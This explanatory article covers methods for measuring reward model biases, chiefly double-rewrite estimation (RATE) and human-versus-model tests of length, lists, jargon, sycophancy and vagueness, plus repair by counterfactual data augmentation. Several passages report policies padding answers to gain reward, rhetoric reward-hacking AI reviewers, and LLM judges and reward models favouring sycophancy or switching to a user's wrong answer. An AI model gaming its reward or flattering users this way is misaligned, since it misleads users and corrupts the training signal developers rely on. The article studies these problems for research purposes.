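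Suppose a developer wants to remove a reward model's bias towards length. The regression gives length a weight of 0.25, of which 0.10 comes from raters' liking for length itself and 0.15 from the extra information in longer answers. If the developer subtracts the full 0.25, the reward model will undervalue information, and the policy will learn to leave useful things out. Without any correction, the policy can gain reward by padding. The right correction is 0.10, but the developer can estimate only the total from the votes.

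Adding more features to the regression helps only up to a point. The developer could include a measure of how much information each answer contains, but the effect of any information that the measure misses will still be counted as an effect of length. Some additions would hide a real effect. If lists make answers seem clearer and people vote for clarity, including a clarity rating would make lists appear not to matter, although adding a list would still win votes.

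The usual formulas also assume that each equal increase in a feature has the same effect. Hou and colleagues point out that people may prefer longer answers only up to a certain length. Researchers can detect such a limit from votes if enough answers exceed it.

Formatting is the easiest of these cues to test experimentally. A voting site could show half of its users an answer with headers and bold text, and the other half the same words in plain paragraphs. Length, tone and jargon are harder to test because an experimenter has to change the words. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of both length and formatting.

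## Rewriting an answer twice to isolate one cue

Researchers usually have a language model reword answers to test length, tone or jargon, because rewording thousands by hand would take too long. But the model also makes changes nobody asked for. Reber and colleagues devised a method called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) that largely cancels these out. A language model rewrites the answer, then rewrites that rewrite, and the researchers compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. When they tested published reward models this way, much of the apparent preference for longer answers disappeared.

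### From the naive estimate to the double rewrite

The average treatment effect compares two versions of every answer that differ only in the cue:

average treatment effect = average over all answers of (score with the cue − score without the cue)

A dataset contains only one of the two versions, so researchers have to find a substitute for the other. The easiest way is to compare different answers:

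naive estimate = average score of answers with the cue − average score of answers without it

This goes wrong whenever answers with the cue also differ in some other way that affects the score. Comparing each answer with a rewritten version of itself avoids that problem. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o make an answer longer, for example, and "change *nothing* else". The single-rewrite estimate is the average of these differences:

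- for an answer that has the cue: score of the original − score of the rewrite without the cue
- for an answer that lacks the cue: score of the rewrite with the cue − score of the original

In one of the paper's examples, a text with typos scores −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to remove an attribute unrelated to quality, but also corrects the typos, and the rewrite scores −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, so the irrelevant attribute seems to lower the score by two points, when the typos actually caused the difference.

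GPT-4o then rewrites its own rewrite to put the attribute back. This last version has the same attribute as the original, but the typos are still gone, and it scores −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is the right answer. The double-rewrite estimate is the average of such differences:

- for an answer that has the cue: score of the second rewrite, with the cue restored − score of the first rewrite, without the cue
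- for an answer that lacks the cue: score of the first rewrite, with the cue added − score of the second rewrite, without the cue

GPT-4o has rewritten both texts in each comparison, so both have its tidy spelling, neat layout and slightly formal tone. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

The effect of a cue can depend on whether the original answer already has it. Lengthening a short answer might raise its score a lot, while trimming a long one might make little difference. RATE therefore estimates the effect separately for answers that started with the cue and answers that started without it, then averages the two estimates, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

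### What has to be true for the errors to cancel

RATE divides a score into two parts:

score = part due to the cue and to whatever rewriting leaves alone + part due to accidental features

Topic and language belong in the first part because GPT-4o doesn't switch from English to Korean when told to sound more cheerful. Spelling, layout and word choice belong in the second. The difference between the two rewrites' scores is the effect of the cue plus the effect of differences in their accidental features. Reber and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, this second effect averages to zero.

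One assumption is that GPT-4o is just as likely to make accidental changes, such as fixing a typo or adding a bulleted list, when it adds a cue as when it removes one. This only has to hold on average. For any single text, one rewrite may be better written than the other, so an estimate based on a few texts can be far off.

RATE also assumes that accidental features add to the score without changing the effect of the cue. Suppose a reward model gives one extra point for length in tidy answers and none in messy ones. If half of the answers in a dataset are messy, the average effect of length is 0.5. If GPT-4o's rewrites are all tidy, the double-rewrite estimate is 1. That estimate is wrong for this dataset, though it may be more useful to a developer whose policy already writes tidy answers.

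The cue also has to make sense for the text. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes so that they are "always the same size". It made the question positive, then negative, which produced a question about clothes that are "annoyingly the same size". The researchers read samples to find such cases, and kept only datasets where the cue usually applied.

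### Tests where the effect is known

Reber and colleagues checked the method on cues that should have no effect. In one experiment, the cue was whether a film review began with a vowel. Typos, the off-target feature, were more common in reviews that began with a vowel.

GPT-4o corrects typos when it rewrites the opening, which raises the score whether it adds or removes the initial vowel. For reviews that begin with a vowel, the single-rewrite estimate subtracts the score of the corrected version, so the vowel seems to lower the score. For the other reviews, the corrected version is the one with the vowel, so the vowel seems to raise the score. These two errors cancel if typos are equally common in both groups, but not if typos are concentrated in one. The double rewrite avoids the problem because neither version in the comparison has the original typos.

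The paper gives four examples of reviews that begin with a vowel, scored by the reward model ArmoRM. The single-rewrite estimates average −0.018, which is large for scores that mostly lie between 0.05 and 0.11. The double-rewrite estimates average 0.0001. In two of the four examples, the first rewrite still begins with a vowel. In one of these, GPT-4o only changed "Up until" to "Until". This is harmless here, but the same failure would hide part of the effect of a cue that did affect scores.

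In another experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier that scored how positive film reviews were. The classifier was accurate enough that length should have had almost no effect on its scores. The researchers then drew samples of 9,148 reviews in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive.

In one of these samples, 75% of the long reviews were positive, compared with 25% of the short ones. A perfect classifier that gave positive reviews 1 and negative reviews 0 would have a naive length effect of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, even though length had no effect on its scores. In the most extreme sample, where all the long reviews were positive and all the short ones negative, the naive effect would be 1. Reber and colleagues found that the naive estimate rose as length and sentiment became more strongly correlated, while the double-rewrite estimate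 stayed close to zero.

This result mainly supports comparing an answer with its own rewrite, because one rewrite is enough to remove the link between length and sentiment across different reviews. The vowel experiment is better evidence for rewriting a second time.

The researchers also measured how helpfulness affected ArmoRM's scores for 5,148 chatbot answers. The true effect was unknown, but it should have stayed the same when they changed how often helpful answers were also complex. The naive estimate rose as the two qualities became more closely linked. Both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, and those from the double rewrite varied less.

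### How much reward models favor length

Reber and colleagues then compared the naive and double-rewrite estimates for three published reward models. They reported effects in standard deviations of the scores so that they could compare models with different scales.

For a model called FsfairX, the double-rewrite estimate of the length effect was much smaller than the naive one. Longer answers in the data were evidently better in other ways, which inflated the naive estimate. Reber and colleagues conclude that the model's length bias may have been overstated.

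This also lowers the estimate of how much length bias OffsetBias removed. The company NCSOFT designed this reward model to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length. OffsetBias did remove the length bias, but FsfairX had less of it than the naive estimate indicated. As a made-up example, suppose the naive length effect fell from 0.8 standard deviations in FsfairX to 0.1 in OffsetBias, while the double-rewrite effect fell from 0.3 to 0. The correction would then have removed 0.3 standard deviations of bias rather than 0.7.

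OffsetBias also gave lower scores to more complex answers, apparently as a side effect of the correction. ArmoRM had little length bias and did not penalize complexity.

The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations written by Reddit users, with ArmoRM's scores before and after each rewrite. Eight answers are too few to measure the effect of length, but they show how much the choice of method matters. The naive estimate is 0.014, the single-rewrite estimate is 0.019, and the double-rewrite estimate is only 0.002 (standard error about 0.003). The length effect is positive for all eight answers with a single rewrite, but for only five with a double rewrite.

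So part of the length bias that researchers have measured in reward models is an artifact of the method, whether they compared different answers or compared an original answer with a language model's rewrite of it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used double rewrites, and the models they tested still preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time, so the bias isn't entirely an artifact of rewriting. A policy in training can also pad its answers much more than GPT-4o does when asked for a longer version, but RATE only compares shorter with longer, so it can't measure what happens as the padding grows.

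### Length is a hard case

The assumption that accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite is less plausible for length. A model tends to add facts or examples when lengthening an answer and delete them when shortening it. The longer version therefore usually has more content, and rewriting twice doesn't cancel the effect of that content. If the extra content raises the score, even the double-rewrite estimate overstates the effect of padding alone.

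The error can also go the other way. In one of the paper's examples, the original answer takes about 70 words to explain why people shake their limbs after stretching. GPT-4o lengthened it to about 115 words by repeating its points, including the phrase "engaging in an action that helps to ease that stress". It then shortened this to a clear version of about 55 words. The short version may have scored best because it was better written, in which case the example is weak evidence about the effect of length.

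The table gives ArmoRM's scores for this answer and for two answers that GPT-4o made less helpful and then more helpful again.

| Subject of the answer and attribute changed | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite effect | Double-rewrite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching, length | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.138 | +0.013 | −0.011 |
| Hit songs, helpfulness | 0.102 | 0.059 | 0.068 | +0.043 | +0.009 |
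| Treatments for anxiety, helpfulness | 0.164 | 0.047 | 0.040 | +0.117 | −0.007 |

For the answer about stretching, length seems to help when measured with a single rewrite and to hurt when measured with a double rewrite. In the other two cases, the double rewrite is clearly the worse measure. The original answer about songs listed five hits from the 2000s, which GPT-4o replaced with "Here are some songs from the 2000s." Asked to make this more helpful, it wrote a friendlier introduction but named no songs. The first rewrite of the answer about anxiety was "There are pills and talking", and the second was a request for more details.

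In these experiments, GPT-4o was given only the text to rewrite, without the user's question, so it couldn't restore what it had deleted. The double-rewrite estimate therefore compares two unhelpful answers and misses most of the effect of helpfulness.

The eight ELI5 answers show signs of the same problem with length. The four long answers lost 0.009 points on average after GPT-4o shortened and then lengthened them, as one would expect if the rewrites dropped some content. The four short ones gained 0.025 points after GPT-4o lengthened and then shortened them, perhaps because it tidied them up or kept some of the material it had added.

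Whether content should count depends on the question. *Text-Transport* (2023), a paper on how text affects readers, distinguishes the isolated effect of an attribute from its natural effect, which includes whatever usually comes with it. For example, optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, so the effect of optimism without the emotion may be hard to interpret. Similarly, a developer who wants to know whether a reward model encourages thorough answers needs the natural effect of length, while testing for padding requires the isolated effect.

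*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses some pairs of answers with similar content and different lengths, and others with similar lengths and different content. The paper uses these pairs to train reward models, but the same design could measure how much of a length effect comes from the content.

### Checking and improving the rewrites

Later researchers have tried to get cleaner rewrites in the first place. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to add a feature to one answer in each of 50 pairs and remove it from the other. Two language models then graded each rewrite from 1 to 10 on whether it changed that feature and nothing else. With a plain instruction, rewrites that added a feature averaged 9.4 from both graders, while rewrites that removed one averaged 8.0 from one grader and 8.4 from the other.

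This gap suggests that removing a feature disturbs the rest of the text more than adding one does, which could bias RATE's estimates. But the extra disturbance might leave the score unchanged on average, and the grades don't show whether it did.

He and colleagues improved the rewrites by having a language model find the passages that contain the feature, then edit them and as little else as possible. This raised the grades for removing a feature to 9.2 and 9.3, close to the 9.5 and 9.6 for adding one. Some of the improvement may come from choosing easier cases, since the method also discards features that don't clearly distinguish the two answers. One of the two graders was GPT-5-mini itself, but the other model's grades were similar.

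Even a small edit can change more than the intended feature. In one example, the answer to "Why can cattle fly?" is a muddled paragraph that seems to say that cattle have wings before denying that they can fly. GPT-5-mini put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front to make the answer direct, and the score rose by 2.7 points. But the edit also made the answer much clearer and more correct. When GPT-5-mini reworded a correct answer to put the same statement after the explanation instead of before it, the score fell by only 1.3 points.

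Another way to cancel off-target changes is to rewrite the original twice, once to strengthen the cue and once to weaken it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* with 120 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each original paper to have more of a given style and, separately, less of it. Five language models then reviewed the rewrites.

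Making a paper's contributions more prominent raised its overall rating by 0.19 points on average, but making them less prominent also raised it, by 0.05. If the two versions differ from the original by equal amounts in opposite directions, rewriting by itself added 0.12 points and prominence added 0.07. Anyone who compared the original only with the more prominent version would have credited prominence with the whole 0.19. Rewrites in formal and plain technical language also both raised the rating, by 0.14 and 0.03 points.

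In this design, each version is rewritten only once, so no second rewrite has to restore lost material. It works best when the original has a moderate amount of the cue, because a rewriter can't tone down a style that is absent. The accidental changes still have to be similar in both directions. The rewriters could also reorganize the papers and change tables and captions, and the automatic checks covered only things like citations, labels and code, so some scientific content may have changed.

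The size of the effect also depended on which model did the rewriting. Under the standard review instructions, papers rewritten to emphasize their favorable results scored higher than papers rewritten to play them down, by 0.30 points when GPT-5.5 was the rewriter and by 0.63 points when Opus 4.8 was. The two models had the same instruction but evidently made changes of different strength or kind. A result from RATE therefore describes the effect of a cue as one particular model writes it, and repeating the test with a second rewriter would show how much the result depends on the model.

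Some researchers discard bad rewrites. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), a study of how companies' language affects financial analysts, used a language model to grade altered transcripts and check them for invented figures or false statements. It discarded every version that didn't get the top grade. The remaining rewrites have fewer errors but are less representative, because texts that are hard to rewrite drop out. The same model, Llama 3 70B, wrote and graded the altered transcripts, so it could have missed its own mistakes.

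A stricter check is to list what should stay the same and confirm that each item did. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) concerns reviews that express opinions on several things, such as a restaurant's food and its service. An edit counts as valid only if it reverses the intended opinion and leaves the others unchanged. For tests of length, researchers could list the factual claims in both versions and keep only the pairs in which the lists match. That would exclude pairs with added or deleted content that a second rewrite can't cancel.

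### When the judge is a person

Reber and colleagues point out that RATE also works with a judge that compares two answers instead of scoring each one. The judge sees both rewrites, and the result is how often it prefers the one with the cue. They had LLM judges in mind, but a human rater can make the same comparison.

Accidental differences distort the result more in this case, even if they favor each version equally often. Suppose a cue adds 0.4 points to an answer's appeal. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose the version with the cue 60% of the time if nothing else differed. Now suppose GPT-4o also happens to write one version 2 points better than the other in each pair, and this favors the version with the cue in half of the pairs. Raters would choose the version with the cue 92% of the time in those pairs and 17% in the rest, or about 54% overall. The measured preference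 is weaker even though the accidental differences in score average to zero.

A weak preference is also harder to detect with human raters, because their judgments are expensive. With one majority verdict on each of 100 pairs, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a result of 54% could easily be chance. Reducing the error to 2 points would take about 625 pairs. A reward model can score tens of thousands of answers at little cost, and it gives the same text the same score every time.

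People who see two versions side by side may also decide based on the most obvious difference. If only one version has a bulleted list, raters might choose based on the list and hardly consider the tone. The effect of the cue would then depend on the accidental changes, and RATE assumes it doesn't. Having different people rate each version separately would reduce this problem but would take more raters, because some people give higher ratings than others.

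*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines the effect of a piece of language on readers as an average over all the ways the rest of the text could vary. Nobody can measure the rest of a text completely, so the paper recommends checking how much an estimate would change if something important had been left out. The surrounding text matters in a double-rewrite test because both versions are in a language model's style. People's preference between two polished answers may not hold for the rougher writing in a dataset like ELI5, even if the off-target changes cancel perfectly.

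Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments for each double-rewritten pair and gave the same kind of pairs to reward models and LLM judges.

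## Five cues tested on people and on reward models

A double rewrite shows how much a cue raises a reward model's score, but not whether people like the cue. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested people and reward models on the same pairs of answers for five cues: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Both almost always preferred lists. People usually rejected padded, jargon-filled and vague answers, while the reward models were evenly split on jargon and chose padded and vague answers more often than not. Training the reward models on extra pairs brought them closer to people on jargon and vagueness, but did little or nothing for the other cues.

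### Making and judging the pairs

For each cue, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the cue, then rewrote that version to remove it. Unlike in Reber and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o saw the question as well as the answer when rewriting, which made it easier to restore lost content.

The questions used to test length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used 78 questions that people had written about language-processing research and generated 22 more like them.

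Three people judged each pair. Each had to choose one version or a tie and give a short reason. For four of the cues, the judges were fluent English speakers recruited online and paid $1 for about four minutes' work. The vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves. They knew what the experiment was testing and could probably tell which version GPT-4o had made vague.

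The same pairs went to four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and to three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, so their results are not four independent pieces of evidence.

### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues use two measures:

skew = pairs in which the version with more of the cue is preferred / all pairs

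miscalibration = pairs on which the model's choice differs from the majority of human raters / all pairs

Skew can be calculated for both people and models. Two judges with the same skew can still disagree often. Suppose that, out of ten pairs, people prefer the padded version in pairs 1 to 5 and a reward model prefers it in pairs 4 to 8. Both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on pairs 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, so the reward model's miscalibration is 60%.

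The table shows the results for people and the average for the four reward models. The figures marked "inferred" are rough estimates from the paper's averages across all five cues.

| Cue | People's skew | Reward models' skew | Reward models' miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | about 90% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | at most 44% (inferred) |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
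| Vagueness | 10–25% (inferred) | about 61% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly below people's | 40.6% |

The reward models preferred the version with the cue in just over 60% of pairs overall, but the average without lists is about 54%.

People disliked padding, jargon and vagueness, but the reward models did not penalize these cues. People strongly preferred lists, and the reward models favored them to a similar degree. Researchers often describe results like these as reward models exaggerating human tastes, but that description doesn't quite fit here, because the reward models did not strongly favor any of the five cues that people only slightly preferred.

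People disliked padding in this test, although longer answers did better in the Arena votes. The longer Arena answers may have won for their extra content, whereas GPT-4o was instructed to make the answers in this test longer without changing anything else.

### Comparing the reward models with simple rules

Despite their low miscalibration for lists, the reward models did slightly worse than a program that always picked the list without reading either answer. People chose the list in about 90% of pairs, so that program would disagree with them only about 10% of the time. A program that always rejected jargon would have a miscalibration of 20.9%, less than half the reward models' rate.

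It also helps to know how often a model would disagree with people if its choices had nothing to do with theirs on any particular pair:

expected miscalibration = people's skew × (1 − model's skew) + model's skew × (1 − people's skew)

For jargon this gives 0.209 × 0.525 + 0.475 × 0.791, or about 48%. The actual figure was over 50%, so the reward models' choices did not predict which jargon-filled answers people would accept. For length the formula gives 53%, and the reward models did better than that. For sycophancy it gives 50% however skewed the model is, because people were evenly split, so the reward models' 40.6% is a modest improvement on guessing.

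### Other differences between the versions

The paper's examples show that the rewrites often changed more than one cue. A padded sentence about exercise also gained jargon like "muscular fortification" and new details such as jogging for 30 minutes a day. If the other padded answers were similar, people's dislike of length could partly be a dislike of jargon.

A bigger problem with the published example for vagueness is that the specific answer is in paragraphs, while the vague one is mostly a bulleted list of eight topics. The reward models preferred lists in nearly 90% of pairs that tested structure, so they might have chosen the vague answer for its format. The researchers would need to compare vague and specific answers in the same format to find out how much of the 61% comes from vagueness.

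Vagueness isn't really a surface cue either. GPT-4o's instruction was to mention many aspects of the topic without enough detail about any of them, which removes content that a reader might need. In the second rewrite, GPT-4o had to make the vague answer specific again and may have invented some of the details, and a specific answer is better only if its details are right.

The jargon result depends on who is reading. GPT-4o wrote one version for "a technically proficient audience" and the other for non-experts. Members of the public judged both and, unsurprisingly, preferred the one written for non-experts. Specialists might have chosen differently, and a reward model that receives only the question and the answer can't determine who asked.

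For lists, the appendix has the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is presumably a printing error, because if GPT-4o had received that instruction, both versions would often have kept their lists, and people would hardly have preferred one so consistently.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) supports the result for lists. It found that people, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly favored certain formatting, including lists, bold text, links and emojis.

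### LLM judges and sycophancy

The LLM judges chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The judges also favored vague answers much more than people did, and they disagreed with people most on length and vagueness.

A developer who replaced human raters with these judges would therefore reward agreement that the raters were indifferent to. But the raters, like those in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, didn't hold the opinions in the questions. Someone who thinks modern art is lazy might like the agreement more.

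The rewriting instruction also told GPT-4o not to be "over the top". People might reject cruder flattery more often, and the judges might too.

*The State of HUMAINE* is a report from Prolific, the company through which Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited most of their raters. In Prolific's study, people choose their own topics, talk to two unnamed models and compare the models. Based on more than 100,000 comparisons, the report concludes that people reward substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that their combined votes would still teach a model to be sycophantic. These findings can both be true because people can reward flattery a little even when they care more about substance.

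The reward models, unlike the LLM judges, chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. If this is true of reward models in general, training against them shouldn't add much sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found something similar by testing three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to continue text and imitate sample answers, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had afterward. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers trained them directly on preference data rather than against a reward model, so the result may not apply to the commercial chatbots in Sharma and colleagues' study.

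### Do the cues come from the training data?

To see where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection, which all four models had trained on. They recorded which answer in each pair was longer and whether each answer had the other cues. The next table covers the pairs in which the answers differed on a cue.

| Cue | Share of pairs in which the answers differed | How often the answer with more of the cue was the preferred one |
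|---|---|---|
| Lists | 26.4% | 65.5% |
| Jargon | 30.9% | 54.4% |
| Length | 96.2% | 46.4% |
| Sycophancy | 5.7% | 47% |
| Vagueness | 47.9% | 4% |

Bharadwaj and colleagues point to imbalances in lists and jargon that a reward model could learn. This is plausible for lists. The imbalance in jargon is small, though it could help explain why the reward models didn't share people's dislike of jargon.

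But the other rows don't fit this explanation. Longer answers lost slightly more often than they won, and vague answers lost almost every time, yet the reward models scored padded and vague answers higher. If the models had simply copied these patterns, they would have penalized vague answers more strongly than people did.

The vagueness figure may be partly an artifact of the labeling. A language model labeled the answers for vagueness, and its instructions identified one as "Chosen Response" and the other as "Rejected Response". This could have made the model more likely to label the rejected answer vague. The labels for lists and jargon have the same weakness, though a list is easier to recognize objectively.

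The paper also calls the preferred answers "human-chosen", but most of the choices in this collection came from machines. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the source of every label in the original 81,973 pairs:

- about 73% from ArmoRM, one of the reward models that Reber and colleagues tested
- about 17% from people
- about 10% from GPT-4

The four reward models trained on a corrected version with roughly 5,000 fewer pairs, nearly all of them labeled by ArmoRM, so the shares are similar. The 65.5% figure for lists therefore mostly reflects which answers ArmoRM scored higher, and may be weak evidence about human raters. The four models learned largely by imitating another reward model, so their mistakes could come from ArmoRM, GPT-4, people, or the language models they were built on.

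Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly the difference in each cue between the two answers in a counterfactual pair correlated with which answer was preferred. The average correlation across the five cues was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. For length, it was −0.09 for people and +0.67 for the model.

These correlations measure something different from skew. If they were based only on which version was longer, with the longer one shown first half the time, a skew of 60.1% would give a correlation of about 0.20. The figure of 0.67 may be higher because it also reflects how much longer the padded version was, or because that reward model differs from the average of the four. The correlations and the skews show a gap between people and models in the same direction, but the correlations don't show that the training data caused it.

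### Repairing the reward models

The researchers tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds constructed pairs to the training data so that a reward model stops relying on a cue. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the cue and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then paired this altered answer with the original preferred answer, which they still marked as better.

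They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each cue and briefly trained each reward model further on them. For lists and jargon, they mixed in 250 ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too unusual.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. Most of the improvement came from two cues:

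- vagueness: miscalibration fell by 22.8 points
- jargon: fell by 17.1 points
- length: fell by 3.4 points
- sycophancy: rose from 40.6% to 44.4%
- lists: rose from 12.6% to 17.3%

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, because the reward models hadn't originally favored lists or sycophancy more than people did.

They then trained on 1,500 pairs covering length, jargon and vagueness together. The models' skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, from 47.5% to about 23% for jargon and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness. Miscalibration fell by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness.

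Did the models learn when people accept jargon, or just to dislike jargon in general? If a model's choices stay unrelated to people's on particular pairs, the formula for expected miscalibration gives:

change in miscalibration = (1 − 2 × people's skew) × change in model's skew

For jargon, people's skew was 0.209 and the models' skew fell by about 24.5 points, so the predicted drop is 0.582 × 24.5, or 14.3 points. The actual drop was 15.1 points. For length, the predicted drop is 4.9 points and the actual drop was 3.6. A general dislike of each cue could explain nearly all of the improvement.

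The same formula shows why the other two cues didn't improve. People were evenly split on sycophancy, so the first factor is close to zero and changing the model's skew can't help. For lists the factor is about −0.8, so reducing the model's preference for lists will make it disagree with people more often.

### Why the added pairs teach a penalty

In all of the constructed pairs, the answer with the cue is also the worse answer, so quality and the cue are still correlated, but now negatively. The reward model can therefore get a pair right either by recognizing quality or by penalizing the cue.

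Suppose, for example, that a Bradley-Terry reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the rejected one and gives jargon a bonus of 0.3. After GPT-4o adds jargon to the rejected answer, the gap is 0.7 and the model gives the better answer a 67% chance of winning. Removing the bonus raises this to 73%, and turning the bonus into a penalty of 1 point raises it to 88%. A larger penalty always improves the fit to these pairs, so nothing in them stops training at zero or at the level that people prefer.

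For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the training data contained only constructed pairs, so the cue never appeared in the better answer. A final skew close to people's, like the one for jargon, may depend on how long the training lasted. Twice as much training might have produced a reward model that rejects useful technical terms.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. People preferred the version with a list about 90% of the time, so adding a list to a rejected answer could make it better than the preferred answer. The pair would still train the reward model to score it lower. Later work by He and colleagues used the same design but checked that the original preferred answer was still better than each altered one.

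Pairs that break the link between a cue and real quality would be more informative. For example, the cue could appear in the better answer half the time, or the model could train on two versions of the same answer marked as a tie. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, a theoretical analysis, identifies this correlation as one of two reasons models learn to rely on a cue in preference training, and proposes training on ties as a remedy.

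The token limit in the extra training could also help explain why length improved so little. The training used at most 512 tokens per text, but answers in the Skywork collection averaged 527 tokens in the original version, so the reward models may never have been trained on the end of many padded answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also checked whether the repair had made the models worse at picking better answers in general. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, scores hardly changed after training on single cues and fell by about 0.9 points after the combined training. These results rule out a collapse in quality, but the test could miss subtler harm. Liu and colleagues found that thousands of prompts in the original Skywork data overlapped with RewardBench, and said it was unclear whether very high RewardBench scores reflected better reward signals or overfitting to the test.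 A repaired model may also start relying on a different cue, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) says the usual tests of such repairs can't detect this.

### How much 100 pairs can show

With 100 pairs, a percentage near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. Testing four reward models does little to reduce this error, because all four results use the same pairs and human verdicts. Some cues apparently had fewer than 100 usable pairs. The human skews of 33.7% and 20.9% are impossible with exactly 100 verdicts, so the researchers probably excluded pairs where ties prevented a majority.

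The differences in skew of about 26 points for length and jargon are roughly four standard errors, too large to be explained by sampling error. The changes in miscalibration after the repair are much less certain for length, lists and sycophancy, at less than 5 points each. The repair may not have helped with length at all, and the increases for lists and sycophancy may be due to chance.

A majority vote among three people can also be noisy, as Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge. If all three chose between two answers by flipping a coin, one answer would still win, so a pair can have a winner even when nobody preferred either answer.

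The verdicts on length are still somewhat informative, since a 66–34 split in favor of the shorter version is more than three standard errors from even. But individual raters' preference was probably weaker than the split implies. If each person independently chose the shorter version 61% of the time, majorities of three would choose it 66% of the time.

Noise also limits how low miscalibration can go. If people chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs for no consistent reason, a reward model could do no better than a miscalibration of 33.7%, which it would get by always choosing the shorter version. If it instead chose the longer version as often as people did, but in pairs unrelated to their choices, its miscalibration would be about 45%. So the researchers' two goals, matching people's skew and matching their individual verdicts, can conflict.

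More raters or more pairs might make the results more reliable. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for checking LLM judges against people, also used three human judgments per item in its main experiments. Judges that passed its test with 300 items usually passed with about 100, so the paper recommends at least 100. But the exact scores kept changing as items were added, and took more items to stabilize where people disagreed more. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that reliable comparisons could require many more raters, with the best number ranging from 9 to 100 per item depending on the dataset and the statistical method.

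To estimate the average effect of a cue, it is probably better to spend money on more pairs than on more raters for the same pairs. Extra raters are more useful for measuring miscalibration, which depends on getting the verdict right for each pair.

### Agreement with people as a goal

Even with unlimited raters, low miscalibration would show only that a reward model chooses as people do, including when a cue such as confidence makes them miss errors.

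People also differ in which answers they prefer. Prolific reports that attempts to predict people's preferences in its data level off at 66% accuracy, and that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. A single score for each answer can't match everyone's preferences, so a developer has to decide whose choices count or use a different standard.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used correctness as the standard instead. They tested five reward models, including three successors to the Skywork models, mainly on questions with known answers. To test the effect of length, they compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with two correct ones on school math problems, one concise (about 171 words) and one wordy (about 477). A good reward model should prefer the correct answer equally often in both comparisons.

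An older model did much better when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove the preference for length, so this may be another case of overcorrection. On a broader test, one of the newer models still tended to score longer answers higher (a correlation of 0.27), perhaps because those answers were better.

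Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When the correct answer began this way, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both versions of an answer were wrong, all five models gave a higher score to the one that sounded sure.

They then tested agreement with users on questions that each reward model normally got right. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models chose it between 24% and 63% of the time. This is more worrying than a preference for agreeable wording about modern art, because the user's suggestion switches the model's choice from a correct answer to a wrong one.

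Where a question has a right answer, a developer can test a reward model against it without also copying the raters' mistakes. Correctness can't replace human judgment on matters such as whether an essay should have headings or how much jargon a reader wants, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests cover only questions with checkable answers.

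## Finding cues that nobody listed in advance

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five cues before they made any pairs, because they had to name a cue to ask GPT-4o to add it. Regressions on named features have the same limit. A reward model could pass tests for all five cues and still reward another cue that nobody listed.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found a cue that few people would have listed in advance. A leading reward model from Skywork tended to score answers to political questions higher when they had three spaces between words instead of one.

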